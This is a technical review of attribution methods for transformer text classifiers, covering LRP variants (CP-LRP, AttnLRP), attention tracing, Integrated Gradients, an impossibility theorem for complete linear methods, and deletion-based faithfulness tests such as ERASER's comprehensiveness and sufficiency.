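Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factor as constants while computing the explanation. A head then becomes a linear layer with weights $p_{ij}$, and the basic sharing rule applies:

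$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k\,p_{kj}}\,R(y_j)$$

LayerNorm also becomes linear, since it now only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, after the "conservative propagation" in the title. Implementing it only requires marking the two quantities as constants in the network's code and running ordinary gradient × input. On the film-review sentences of the SST-2 dataset, the method took 0.012 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient × input.

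The scores then added up to the right total, apart from small losses that Ali and colleagues attributed to biases. The scores also ranked words better. In one test, the researchers started with a text of unknown-word tokens, restored the original words from the highest-scored to the lowest, and measured the average probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, this average was 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with only the attention weights fixed, 0.907 with only LayerNorm fixed, and 0.908 with both. Nearly all of the gain came from fixing LayerNorm. Later researchers have disputed fixing the attention weights.

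CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so it sends no relevance to the queries and keys. If "not" affects a prediction mainly by making CLS attend less to "good", CP-LRP assigns "not" no relevance for that effect. It assigns "not" relevance only for the content that the token's own value vectors pass on. This restores the total relevance but leaves out how the network computed the attention weights.

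Implementations that are all called LRP can also differ. According to Arras and colleagues, the earliest code for LRP on transformers, including the code from Ali and colleagues, applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the activation functions of the feed-forward networks.

### Dividing relevance between two factors

The alternative is to give the attention weights a share of the relevance. This requires a rule for products, since a head multiplies attention weights by values. For a product $u\cdot v$, the gradient-based rule assigns the full relevance to each factor, so the total doubles.

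Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, corrected the total by rescaling. If $R$ is the relevance to be divided, and $R^u$ and $R^v$ are the totals that the faulty rule gives the two factors, each element of u gets

$$\bar R^u_i=R^u_i\cdot\frac{|R^u|}{|R^u|+|R^v|}\cdot\frac{R}{R^u}$$

and v gets the corresponding amount. For a simple product, each factor ends up with half.

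Chefer and colleagues apply the same formula to residual connections, where the basic rule conserves the total but can produce very large shares. Suppose a block's input contributes 1,001, the block itself contributes −1,000, and their sum, 1, has a relevance of 1. The basic rule gives shares of 1,001 and −1,000. Rescaling changes these to about 0.5 each, which is stable but gives a positive share to the block that lowered the sum. Chefer and colleagues prove that each of the two totals always lies between zero and R, so the formula reverses the sign of a branch's relevance whenever that branch opposes the result.

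Chefer and colleagues combine LRP with gradients, so their final scores are not strictly LRP scores. In each layer, they multiply the relevance of the attention weights by the gradient, set negative products to zero, average over heads and add the identity matrix. They then multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as attention rollout does. Unlike rollout, their method gives different scores for different classes, but it cannot show that a word counted against the class. They evaluated it on text by comparing its explanations with passages that people had marked, which tests whether explanations are plausible rather than faithful.

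AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance of a product equally from the start. If O = AV is the product of attention weights and values, then

$$R_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}},\qquad R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

apart from a small stabilising term in the denominators. The values get half of the relevance and the attention weights the other half. The attention weights come from a softmax over the matching scores $z_i$, so the relevance must pass back through the softmax before it can reach the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues replace the softmax with its best linear approximation at the actual input and obtain

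$$R_{z_i}=z_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_k R_k\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the attention weight on token i and $R_i$ its relevance. What arrives at the matching scores is again split equally, between queries and keys.

AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve relevance in the ordinary sense. If two tokens have matching scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If all the relevance, 1, belongs to the first weight, the rule passes on 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 to the first matching score and nothing to the second. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.76 to a hidden bias, arguing that a softmax over N tokens has one because it still produces weights of 1/N when all its inputs are zero. With matching scores of 8 and 0, the rule passes on only about 0.003. When a head attends almost entirely to one token, AttnLRP therefore assigns almost no relevance to the queries and keys that directed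 it there.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and reported that it was more faithful than the alternatives. Arras and colleagues later derived a simpler implementation that, like CP-LRP, uses a modified gradient × input. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) extends the method with attribution to token positions.

### The same function with different scores

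Many different classifier programs can compute the same function and so make the same predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that such programs should receive the same explanation, a requirement called implementation invariance. They also showed that LRP violates it in networks with simple activation functions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rule violates it too.

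Their example is the function $y=x_1x_2x_3$ at the point (2, 3, 4), where y = 24. A program can compute this as $(x_1x_2)x_3$. The final multiplication splits the relevance of 24 into 12 for the product $x_1x_2$ and 12 for $x_3$, and the first multiplication splits its 12 into 6 and 6, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). A program that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead gives 12 to $x_1$ and divides the other 12 equally between $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the scores are (12, 6, 6). The most important input changes from $x_3$ to $x_1$, although the two programs give the same output for every input.

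The other methods' attributions can be computed at the same point. For CP-LRP, $x_1x_2$ is treated in the table as the attention weight and $x_3$ as the value.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, grouped as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, grouped as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| CP-LRP, with $x_1x_2$ held fixed | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
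| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing with zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

When three inputs are multiplied together, setting any one to zero makes the output zero, so all three are equally necessary. AttnLRP conserves the total relevance whatever the order of multiplication, but the order determines how it divides that relevance among the inputs. Attention without the softmax has this structure, with a query, a key and a value as the three factors. The value gets half of the relevance and the query and key get a quarter each, only because the network multiplies the query by the key first.

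You et al. then trained a small attention network without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Without the softmax, computing $(QK^T)V$ or $Q(K^TV)$ with the same weights gives the same result. Both versions classified 85% of digits correctly, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each gave the two versions identical scores.

This experiment does not carry over directly to BERT, because the softmax between the two multiplications prevents regrouping them. You et al. suggest that standard attention may have the same problem but do not demonstrate it. The practical risk is greater where software applies LRP automatically. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works through the graph of operations that a deep-learning library records during the forward pass. If such a tool splits relevance equally between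 the factors of a product, rewriting a formula in an equivalent form could change the explanation.

Implementation invariance is also a weak guarantee, since a method that gave every token the same score would satisfy it. Integrated Gradients satisfied it in the digit experiment, yet its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores.

### Leave-one-out agreement on BERT

You and colleagues next compared the methods on two publicly available BERT-base sentiment classifiers. One had been fine-tuned on short sentences from film reviews (SST) and the other on whole reviews (IMDb). For each text, they blocked attention to one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and calculated the Pearson correlation between these leave-one-out scores and each method's scores. This correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and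 0 if they have no linear relationship.

They also removed tokens cumulatively, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up. With a good ranking, the output should fall quickly in the first order and stay high for longer in the second. The "deletion gap" in the table is the average output in the second order minus that in the first, so larger is better.

| Method | SST correlation | SST deletion gap | IMDb correlation | IMDb deletion gap |
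|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on SST, but there is almost no difference on IMDb. You et al. suggest this is because longer texts contain more correlated features. Even CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 is modest, accounting for only about a quarter of the variation in leave-one-out scores. The Integrated Gradients result needs some caution because its scores depend on the baseline input, and because You et al. rescaled each text's scores to sum to one before correlating them. If a text's scores had a negative total, dividing by it would reverse the sign of every score and therefore of that text's correlation.

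In this comparison, CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ only in how they treat attention, so You and colleagues blame AttnLRP's softmax rule for much of the disagreement. They describe two ways the rule can fail. First, when all matching scores are equal, the softmax still spreads attention evenly over the tokens, and LRP may credit the tokens for this default even though none of them caused it. Second, the rule relies on the slope at the actual input. Removing a token can be a large change, and the slope may badly underestimate its effect.

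To locate the problem, You et al. switched BERT's layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP one by one and in groups. On SST, switching only layer 10 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, and switching layers 7 to 12 raised it to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDb results support this less well, since switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while switching the first seven raised it to 0.30.

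### Leave-one-out is not the true explanation

You et al. describe leave-one-out as the ground truth for importance, and their case against AttnLRP depends on this. But leave-one-out gave "superb" and "wonderful" scores of zero in the toy review. A method that gave such interchangeable words high scores would correlate weakly with leave-one-out but would describe the source of the prediction better.

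Their own deletion results support the same point. On SST, removing the tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest reduced the average output to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP and 0.33 for leave-one-out, so the supposed ground truth performed worst. On IMDb, leave-one-out's deletion gap was less than half that of either LRP variant. The procedure could explain part of this, because You and colleagues removed tokens from the long reviews in blocks of 16, while leave-one-out had scored them individually. But redundancy would produce the same pattern. Removing one word of praise from a long review changes little because other praise remains, so single-word effects are a poor guide to the large effect of removing many words together.

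The deletion results do not establish that AttnLRP is the better method. Its advantage over CP-LRP in the SST deletion gap is only 0.04, and CP-LRP does better on IMDb. The gap also varies with the layers in which CP-LRP is used. On SST, it was 0.98 when You and colleagues used CP-LRP in every layer except the first and 0.79 when they included the first, a difference nearly five times as large as that between the two methods. Deletion is also biased because it runs BERT on texts with many missing words, which fine-tuning did not prepare it for. You and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this weakness in leave-one-out.

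Their comparison does support the narrower claim that CP-LRP is a better choice than AttnLRP or Integrated Gradients for predicting, with little compute, the effect of blocking one token in a short sentence. That effect is a fact about the model. Neither LRP variant predicts it well for long reviews. You and colleagues propose deriving a single rule for a whole attention block, which might avoid both the grouping problem and the softmax problem, but they have not built one.

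### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

Completeness itself imposes a further limit, which better propagation rules cannot remove. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider a user who wants to infer from the scores how the model behaves near a particular input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that feature at all. The user applies a test to the scores that gives a yes-or-no answer.

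The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear, so the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each. If a model simply adds one function per feature, each feature's score then comes from its own function.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It must include functions that combine one behaviour near the input with quite different behaviour farther away, towards the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

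Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. For any such method, and any test based on its scores, the theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the test answers "yes" when that is correct, and specificity is the probability that it answers "no" when that is correct. Each is taken for the model on which the test does worst, out of all models in the class. A coin flip that ignores the scores already has a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1.

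The idea of the proof can be shown with a single feature. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, and take two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both models, but increasing x slightly raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. A test that uses only the score has the same probability p of returning "rises" for both models. It is therefore correct for the first with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can build such a pair into the function for any one of them.

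The theorem does not formally cover LRP, whose scores depend on how the network computes the function as well as on the function itself. But conservation leads to the same problem. In a network with one input feature and no biases, LRP's score for that feature equals the output, regardless of the function's slope at that input.

In text, the nearest equivalent of a small change is replacing one word. Suppose Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline gives "dull" a score of −1.4, and a user wants to know whether replacing it with "slow" would make the prediction positive. The score summarises a path from the masked text to the actual text, and "slow" may be far from that path. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data and images, so how often such inferences fail for BERT still has to be tested.

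The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so scores may still be informative about a particular classifier that behaves smoothly between baseline and input. Completeness guarantees only that the scores divide up the difference from the baseline, and the theorem does not contradict this. The theorem also does not apply to methods that are not complete. The plain gradient, for example, correctly gives the effect of an extremely small change, although no word replacement is that small. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model directly. For the user wondering about "slow", that means running the classifier once more with the new word.

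*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), argues that when two features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable across retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to the output. If "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, one training run may rely on the first and another on the second. A faithful ranking must then change between runs. A ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe at least one of the models or declare a tie, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, which confirms the deductions but does not show that the definitions fit a BERT classifier, whose words are seldom perfectly collinear. They propose averaging SHAP scores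 over an ensemble of models. The average is more stable, but it describes the ensemble rather than the one model whose prediction needs explaining.

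## Wu and Ong's comparison of four methods on sentiment classifiers

In January 2021, Wu and Ong released a comparison of four attribution methods on BERT sentiment classifiers. The methods were gradient sensitivity, which scores a word by the size of its gradient; gradient × input; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP); and Layerwise Attention Tracing, which follows attention weights back from the last layer to the words. Wu and Ong deleted the highest-scored words to see how far accuracy fell, retrained the classifiers to see whether the scores stayed the same, and compared the scores that the same word received in different datasets. Attention tracing gave consistent scores across training runs and datasets, but deleting the words it ranked highest lowered accuracy little more than deleting random words did.

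### The earlier case for attention tracing

Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020) had introduced the method a few months earlier in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, using a much smaller Transformer with six layers and four to five million parameters. They trained one version on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences in five classes from "very negative" to "very positive", and another on 114 transcripts of people recounting emotional events in their lives. Listeners had rated the mood of these accounts from moment to moment.

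Wu and colleagues averaged each word's attention score over all its occurrences and ranked the words. High-scoring words included "sorry", "painful" and "unsatisfying" in the film reviews, and "congratulations", "freaking" and "comfortable" in the life stories. To check this impression, they used a lexicon in which volunteers had rated nearly 14,000 words from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). Attention scores have no sign, so very negative and very positive words should both score high and neutral words low. They tested for this U shape by fitting

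$$A_w=b_0+b_1\,\mathrm{Val}_w+b_2\,\mathrm{Val}_w^2$$

where $A_w$ is a word's average attention score and $\mathrm{Val}_w$ its rating. A positive $b_2$ means that the curve bends upwards at both ends. It came out at 0.283 for the film reviews and 0.242 for the life stories, each with a standard error of about 0.04, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Gradient scores showed no clear U shape in either dataset. Wu and colleagues concluded that attention weights encode emotional meaning and may help explain a model's behaviour, though they described the debate over attention as unresolved.

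The U shape was real but weak. In the film-review comparison, a t value of 7.04 across 2,335 words means that the curve explains only about 2% of the variation in attention scores that a straight line leaves unexplained. For the life stories, it explains between 5% and 6%. The film-review attention scores also correlated at 0.80 with the gradient scores, so the test separated two methods that agreed about most words.

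By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, a match with the lexicon is evidence only of plausibility, because the lexicon records how people feel about words and contains no information about the network. Wu and colleagues did not delete the words with high attention scores to test whether the model needed them.

### Deleting the highest-scored words

Wu and Ong ran that test on BERT-base, which they fine-tuned separately on four datasets. Accuracy was 56.9% on SST-5, 74.2% on a dataset from the SemEval series of language-processing competitions, 89.0% on IMDb film reviews, and 66.0% on Yelp-5, a set of customer reviews rated one to five stars. The low figures partly reflect the number of classes, since random guessing would get 20% right with five classes and 50% with two.

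Deleting the words ranked highest by gradient sensitivity, gradient × input or LRP reduced accuracy by similar amounts. Deleting those ranked highest by attention tracing reduced it about as much as deleting random words. Accuracy is a coarse measure, because it changes only when the predicted class changes. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.55, the prediction is still "positive" and accuracy stays the same. A method could therefore find words with moderate influence whose deletion does not reduce accuracy, although deleting the words found by the other three methods did reduce it.

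Attention tracing ignores the class being explained. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, confirmed that attention rollout, a closely related method, does too. They ranked the tokens of each text once for the predicted class and once for another class, and the two rankings had a correlation of 1.00 on all four of their datasets. Ignoring the class doesn't seem to explain why attention tracing failed, though, because Wu and Ong's gradient sensitivity scores also didn't distinguish between the classes on IMDb, and gradient sensitivity still did far better. IMDb has two classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient for "negative" is the gradient for "positive" with every sign reversed. Wu and Ong used only the gradient's length, which is the same for both classes.

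A more likely cause is that attention tracing ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward networks, the classification head and the residual connections. The effect of ignoring the residual connections grows with depth. Suppose a text has two tokens, and in every layer each gives 0.7 of its attention to itself and 0.3 to the other. If tracing starts from the first token and ignores residual connections, the two tokens receive scores of 0.502 and 0.498 after six layers, and 0.50001 and 0.49999 after twelve. Adding the identity matrix, as rollout does, gives 0.56 and 0.44 after six layers and 0.507 and 0.493 after twelve. Real attention patterns are less regular, but repeated mixing can blur the differences between tokens in the same way, and BERT-base has twice as many layers as the model Wu and colleagues designed the method for.

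Attention methods may not reliably pick out sentiment words. Wu and colleagues found that common function words did not receive high attention scores in their small model. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), attention rollout often emphasised these words, along with punctuation and the CLS token, and sometimes gave sentiment words less weight. This observation comes from inspecting highlighted examples, so it too concerns plausibility.

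### Gradient × input and LRP on equal terms

The similar results for gradient × input and LRP were unexpected, because LRP had done better on earlier networks. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) found in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* that LRP beat a gradient-based method on a five-class sentiment task. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) reports a deletion test on SST-5 with the same kind of network. LRP matched a method that hides one word at a time, with an accuracy change of nearly 100%, compared with 66% for gradient × input.

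Wu and Ong's scoring method may have narrowed the gap. They discarded the scores' signs, so LRP could no longer separate words that support a class from words that oppose it. They also reduced each gradient × input vector to its length, which works much better on BERT than taking its mean.

Their version of LRP was also early. It ignored the derivatives of GELU, the activation function in BERT's feed-forward networks. Passing relevance through an activation function unchanged is common practice in LRP, but GELU can produce negative outputs. For an input of −1, it gives about −0.16, while the older ReLU function gives 0. Chefer and colleagues warn that negative values can make LRP numerically unstable at residual connections. Better rules for attention and normalisation did not appear until 2022.

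Han and colleagues' deletion results for BERT-base show how much the version of LRP matters. They removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how far the class probability fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, so larger numbers are better.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
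| Attention rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| LRP through the whole network, early rules | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.310 | 0.233 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |

The early form of LRP did worse than rollout on every dataset, the reverse of what Wu and Ong's results suggest. Chefer et al.'s method, which combines relevance with gradients and attention, did better than both. In experiments by You et al. (2025), also on BERT, newer LRP rules outperformed rollout by a wide margin. Wu and Ong's LRP result therefore applies to their implementation, not the whole LRP family.

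Newer forms of LRP have also outperformed gradients on other kinds of transformer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures of language models. Altering the tokens selected by either CP-LRP or AttnLRP corrected all 60, while altering those selected by the plain gradient corrected 96.7% and took more alterations. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested models that identify cell types from genes. LRP scored far above attention rollout, and gradient × input scored below both. Neither study tested a BERT text classifier, but they give little reason to expect gradient × input and LRP to be equally good in general.

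### A second training run and shared words

For the retraining test, Wu and Ong fine-tuned their classifiers with a different seed and correlated the new attribution scores with the old ones. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 across methods and datasets, and all four methods, including attention tracing, passed.

Wu and Ong then compared the scores of words that occurred in more than one dataset, as a test of whether the methods capture meanings that carry over between similar tasks. If "disappointing" matters to a classifier of film reviews, it should presumably also matter to a classifier of restaurant reviews. For all four methods, a word's average scores in different datasets correlated strongly.

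Averages can hide disagreement about individual texts. Suppose "funny" scores 0.9 in one review and 0.1 in another under the first classifier, and the reverse under the second. The average is 0.5 for both classifiers, although their scores differ by 0.8 in each review. The test also assumes that classifiers for different subjects should rely on the same words. "Slow" is a complaint about a restaurant's service but can be praise for a film, and a faithful method should reflect any such difference between the models.

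The classifiers also had much in common before fine-tuning. The example command on *BERT LRP*, Wu and Ong's public code page, starts from Google's pretrained BERT and trains it for three passes through SST-5 with a chosen seed. Changing the seed does not change the pretrained parameters. If fine-tuning leaves most of the attention patterns unchanged, attention tracing will give similar scores in every run and on every dataset, whatever the classifier has learned about sentiment. Wu and Ong did not test this explanation. Tracing attention through BERT before fine-tuning would have shown how much of the consistency was already there.

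### Consistent scores can be wrong

Attention tracing's mixed results are the most useful finding in the paper because they separate consistency from faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. If a method scored every word by its number of letters, its scores would be identical across seeds and datasets but would contain no information about any model. Consistency tests can't detect this because they compare scores only with other scores, while deletion tests compare them with the classifier's behaviour.

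Low consistency would not have proved a method unfaithful either, because the two classifiers may rely on different words. Determining whether a correlation of 0.73 comes from such differences or from errors in the method would require independent evidence of how much the classifiers had changed.

Some researchers put more trust in stability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust, reproducible interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, but accepts that the connection may depend on how one measures faithfulness. Stability may well be useful for ruling out explanations that change for no reason, but attention tracing on BERT shows why stability alone isn't enough to accept an explanation.

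The case against attention tracing depends on deletion being a reasonable test. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, object that many evaluations treat their own metric as the ground truth and only measure how closely each method agrees with it. Deletion also feeds BERT unnatural sentences, which could distort comparisons between methods that all do fairly well. A flawed test is a less likely explanation when one method does about as well as chance and three others clearly do better on the same classifiers.

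### How much guidance the results give

Wu and Ong promise "solid guidance" on using attribution methods with BERT in their abstract, but only "initial guidance" in their conclusion, which is more accurate. Their results are a good reason not to use Layerwise Attention Tracing to find the words a BERT sentiment classifier depends on, but they don't help much in choosing among the other three methods.

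Wu and Ong present the deletion results only as curves, so small differences between those three are hard to judge. Two training runs allow just one comparison for each method and dataset, so the variation in the correlation across seeds is unknown. Ten runs would have provided 45 pairs to compare. All four tasks concern sentiment, where single words often carry much of the meaning, so the results may not hold for tasks that depend on the relation between two sentences.

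The paper also seems never to have been formally published. The computer-science bibliography DBLP lists it only as a preprint, and Wu and Ong's code page cites it as a manuscript. The 2020 paper on attention tracing, however, appeared in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. A reader who looked only for published work would therefore find the favourable evidence for attention tracing but miss the deletion test it failed.

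Wu and Ong did not report how often the methods agreed about individual sentences. Similar deletion curves do not show that they agreed, because two methods can reduce accuracy equally by removing different words. In a review containing "tedious" and "badly acted", one method might rank "tedious" first and another "badly". Deleting either word could be enough to change the prediction, so the curves would look the same even though a user would see two different explanations of the review.

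## Tests that delete or mask words

If a classifier relies on a word, removing that word should change its output. Deletion tests therefore evaluate an attribution method by removing the words it scored highest and measuring how far the output falls. Wu and Ong's case against attention tracing came from such a test, as does much of the other evidence on which methods are faithful. The results depend on how many words the test removes, what replaces them, and how the classifier behaves when much of a text is missing.

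### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two most common measures. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each label. The texts range from sentence pairs with an average of 16 tokens to medical articles with nearly 4,800. For a text x, let $r_k$ be the k tokens with the highest attribution scores, and let p be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text. Then

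$$\mathrm{comp}_k=p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k),\qquad \mathrm{suff}_k=p(x)-p(r_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing the highest-scored tokens, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain, so a low value is good. Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" a 0.88 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.25 without "superb" and rises to 0.97 when only "superb" remains. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is 0.63. Its sufficiency is −0.09 because "dull" lowers the probability for the full review.

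Both measures need a value for k. One can average over several sizes, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, or use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages over every step of a deletion sequence. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, give it for one text as

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k)\big]$$

and then take the mean over all texts. L is the largest number of tokens removed.

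AOPC uses most-relevant-first deletion, which removes the highest-scored tokens first. The "deletion gap" reported by You et al. used both this order and least-relevant-first deletion, which removes the lowest-scored tokens first. When least-relevant-first deletion has left only k tokens, they are the k highest-scored ones, so its curve shows sufficiency for every k.

DeYoung and colleagues presented their measures as a simple first version. They called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, and partly for that reason they made the test data public.

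### More deletions can reverse the result

The three-word classifier, $f=\min(1,x_1+x_2)+0.2\,x_3$, shows how much the results depend on k. Its output for "superb", "wonderful" and "witty" together is 1.2. Leave-one-out ranks "witty" first, and Integrated Gradients ranks it last. The table applies both measures to the classifier's output because it doesn't produce probabilities.

| Words removed or kept | Comprehensiveness, leave-one-out | Comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients | Sufficiency, leave-one-out | Sufficiency, Integrated Gradients |
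|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out scores better when one word is deleted. Deleting its top-ranked word, "witty", lowers the output by 0.2, while deleting the top-ranked word from Integrated Gradients, "superb" or "wonderful", changes nothing. Integrated Gradients scores better when two words are deleted, because deleting both "superb" and "wonderful" lowers the output by 1.0. The top two words from leave-one-out are "witty" and one of the others, and deleting them still lowers the output by only 0.2. Sufficiency reverses both results, favouring Integrated Gradients when one word is kept and leave-one-out when two are kept.

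Averaging hides these reversals, but the ranking still depends on L. With L = 3, the AOPC is 0.40 for leave-one-out and 0.55 for Integrated Gradients, but with L = 1 leave-one-out scores higher, at 0.1 compared with 0.

A method can even do worse than chance. Deleting two of the three words at random lowers the output by 0.47 on average, more than twice as much as deleting the two that leave-one-out ranks highest. Leave-one-out gives a score of zero to words that can replace each other, so the test deletes them last.

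### Gradient methods in the diagnostic study

Atanasova and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of this kind in 2020. They trained BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM from five seeds each on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), classifying film reviews, and classifying the sentiment of tweets. They compared the gradient, gradient × input and guided backpropagation (which passes back only positive gradients) with occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME.

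They rated each method on five diagnostic properties:

- agreement with the words that annotators marked;
- confidence indication, or how well the attribution scores predict the model's confidence;
- faithfulness, which they measured by deletion;
- rationale consistency, or whether two trained models with similar internal activations on a text also get similar explanations for it;
- dataset consistency, which makes the same comparison between two texts in one model.

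The deletion test masks 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures the area under the curve of the model's performance. A smaller area is better. The table gives the results for BERT, using the L2 norm for both gradient methods. "Overall" is the average of the five properties, each scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | e-SNLI overall | Reviews overall | Tweets overall | e-SNLI area | Reviews area | Tweets area |
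|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Across the nine combinations of network and task, a gradient method always came first or second overall, and LIME came first in two. Gradient methods also needed far less computation. On e-SNLI with BERT, sampled Shapley values took about 330 times as much. Methods that perturb the input did better on confidence indication, which is unsurprising because they compute their scores from changes in the model's confidence.

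The deletion results support the overall finding for short texts, where masking the tokens that either gradient method ranked highest damaged BERT's performance much faster than masking random tokens. They do not support it for film reviews. The gradient norm beat random scores by only 0.2 points, and its results had a standard deviation of about 9 across the five training runs. Every other method in the table did worse than random, and occlusion did much worse. Redundancy in the reviews is a plausible reason, as it was for leave-one-out's weak deletion result on long reviews. The reviews also averaged 835 tokens, more than the 512 that BERT accepts.

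Atanasova and colleagues give only one random result per task for all three networks, so the chance level for BERT alone is uncertain. On e-SNLI, their result for sampled Shapley values matches the random result exactly, including the standard deviation, possibly because of a copying error.

The study did not test Integrated Gradients, although Crothers and colleagues cite the study's findings as their reason for choosing that method. The methods that did well were simpler gradient methods, mostly in their L2 versions.

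### Lost evidence or an odd input

The probability may fall because the text has lost evidence for the class, or because the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A review with half its words masked is out-of-distribution for an ordinary BERT classifier.

Crothers and colleagues describe a classifier of film-review phrases that rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1% positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with the unknown-word token lowered the score to 71.7%. Replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%, although only "words" was left. The last score shows that this classifier tends to output "positive" when almost every word is masked, since it can hardly reflect evidence in the text.

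In the film-review phrases, which averaged 12 tokens, masking two words moved BERT's internal vectors far from those of complete phrases. In Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens, each mask moved the vectors less, but changing the predicted class took many more masks.

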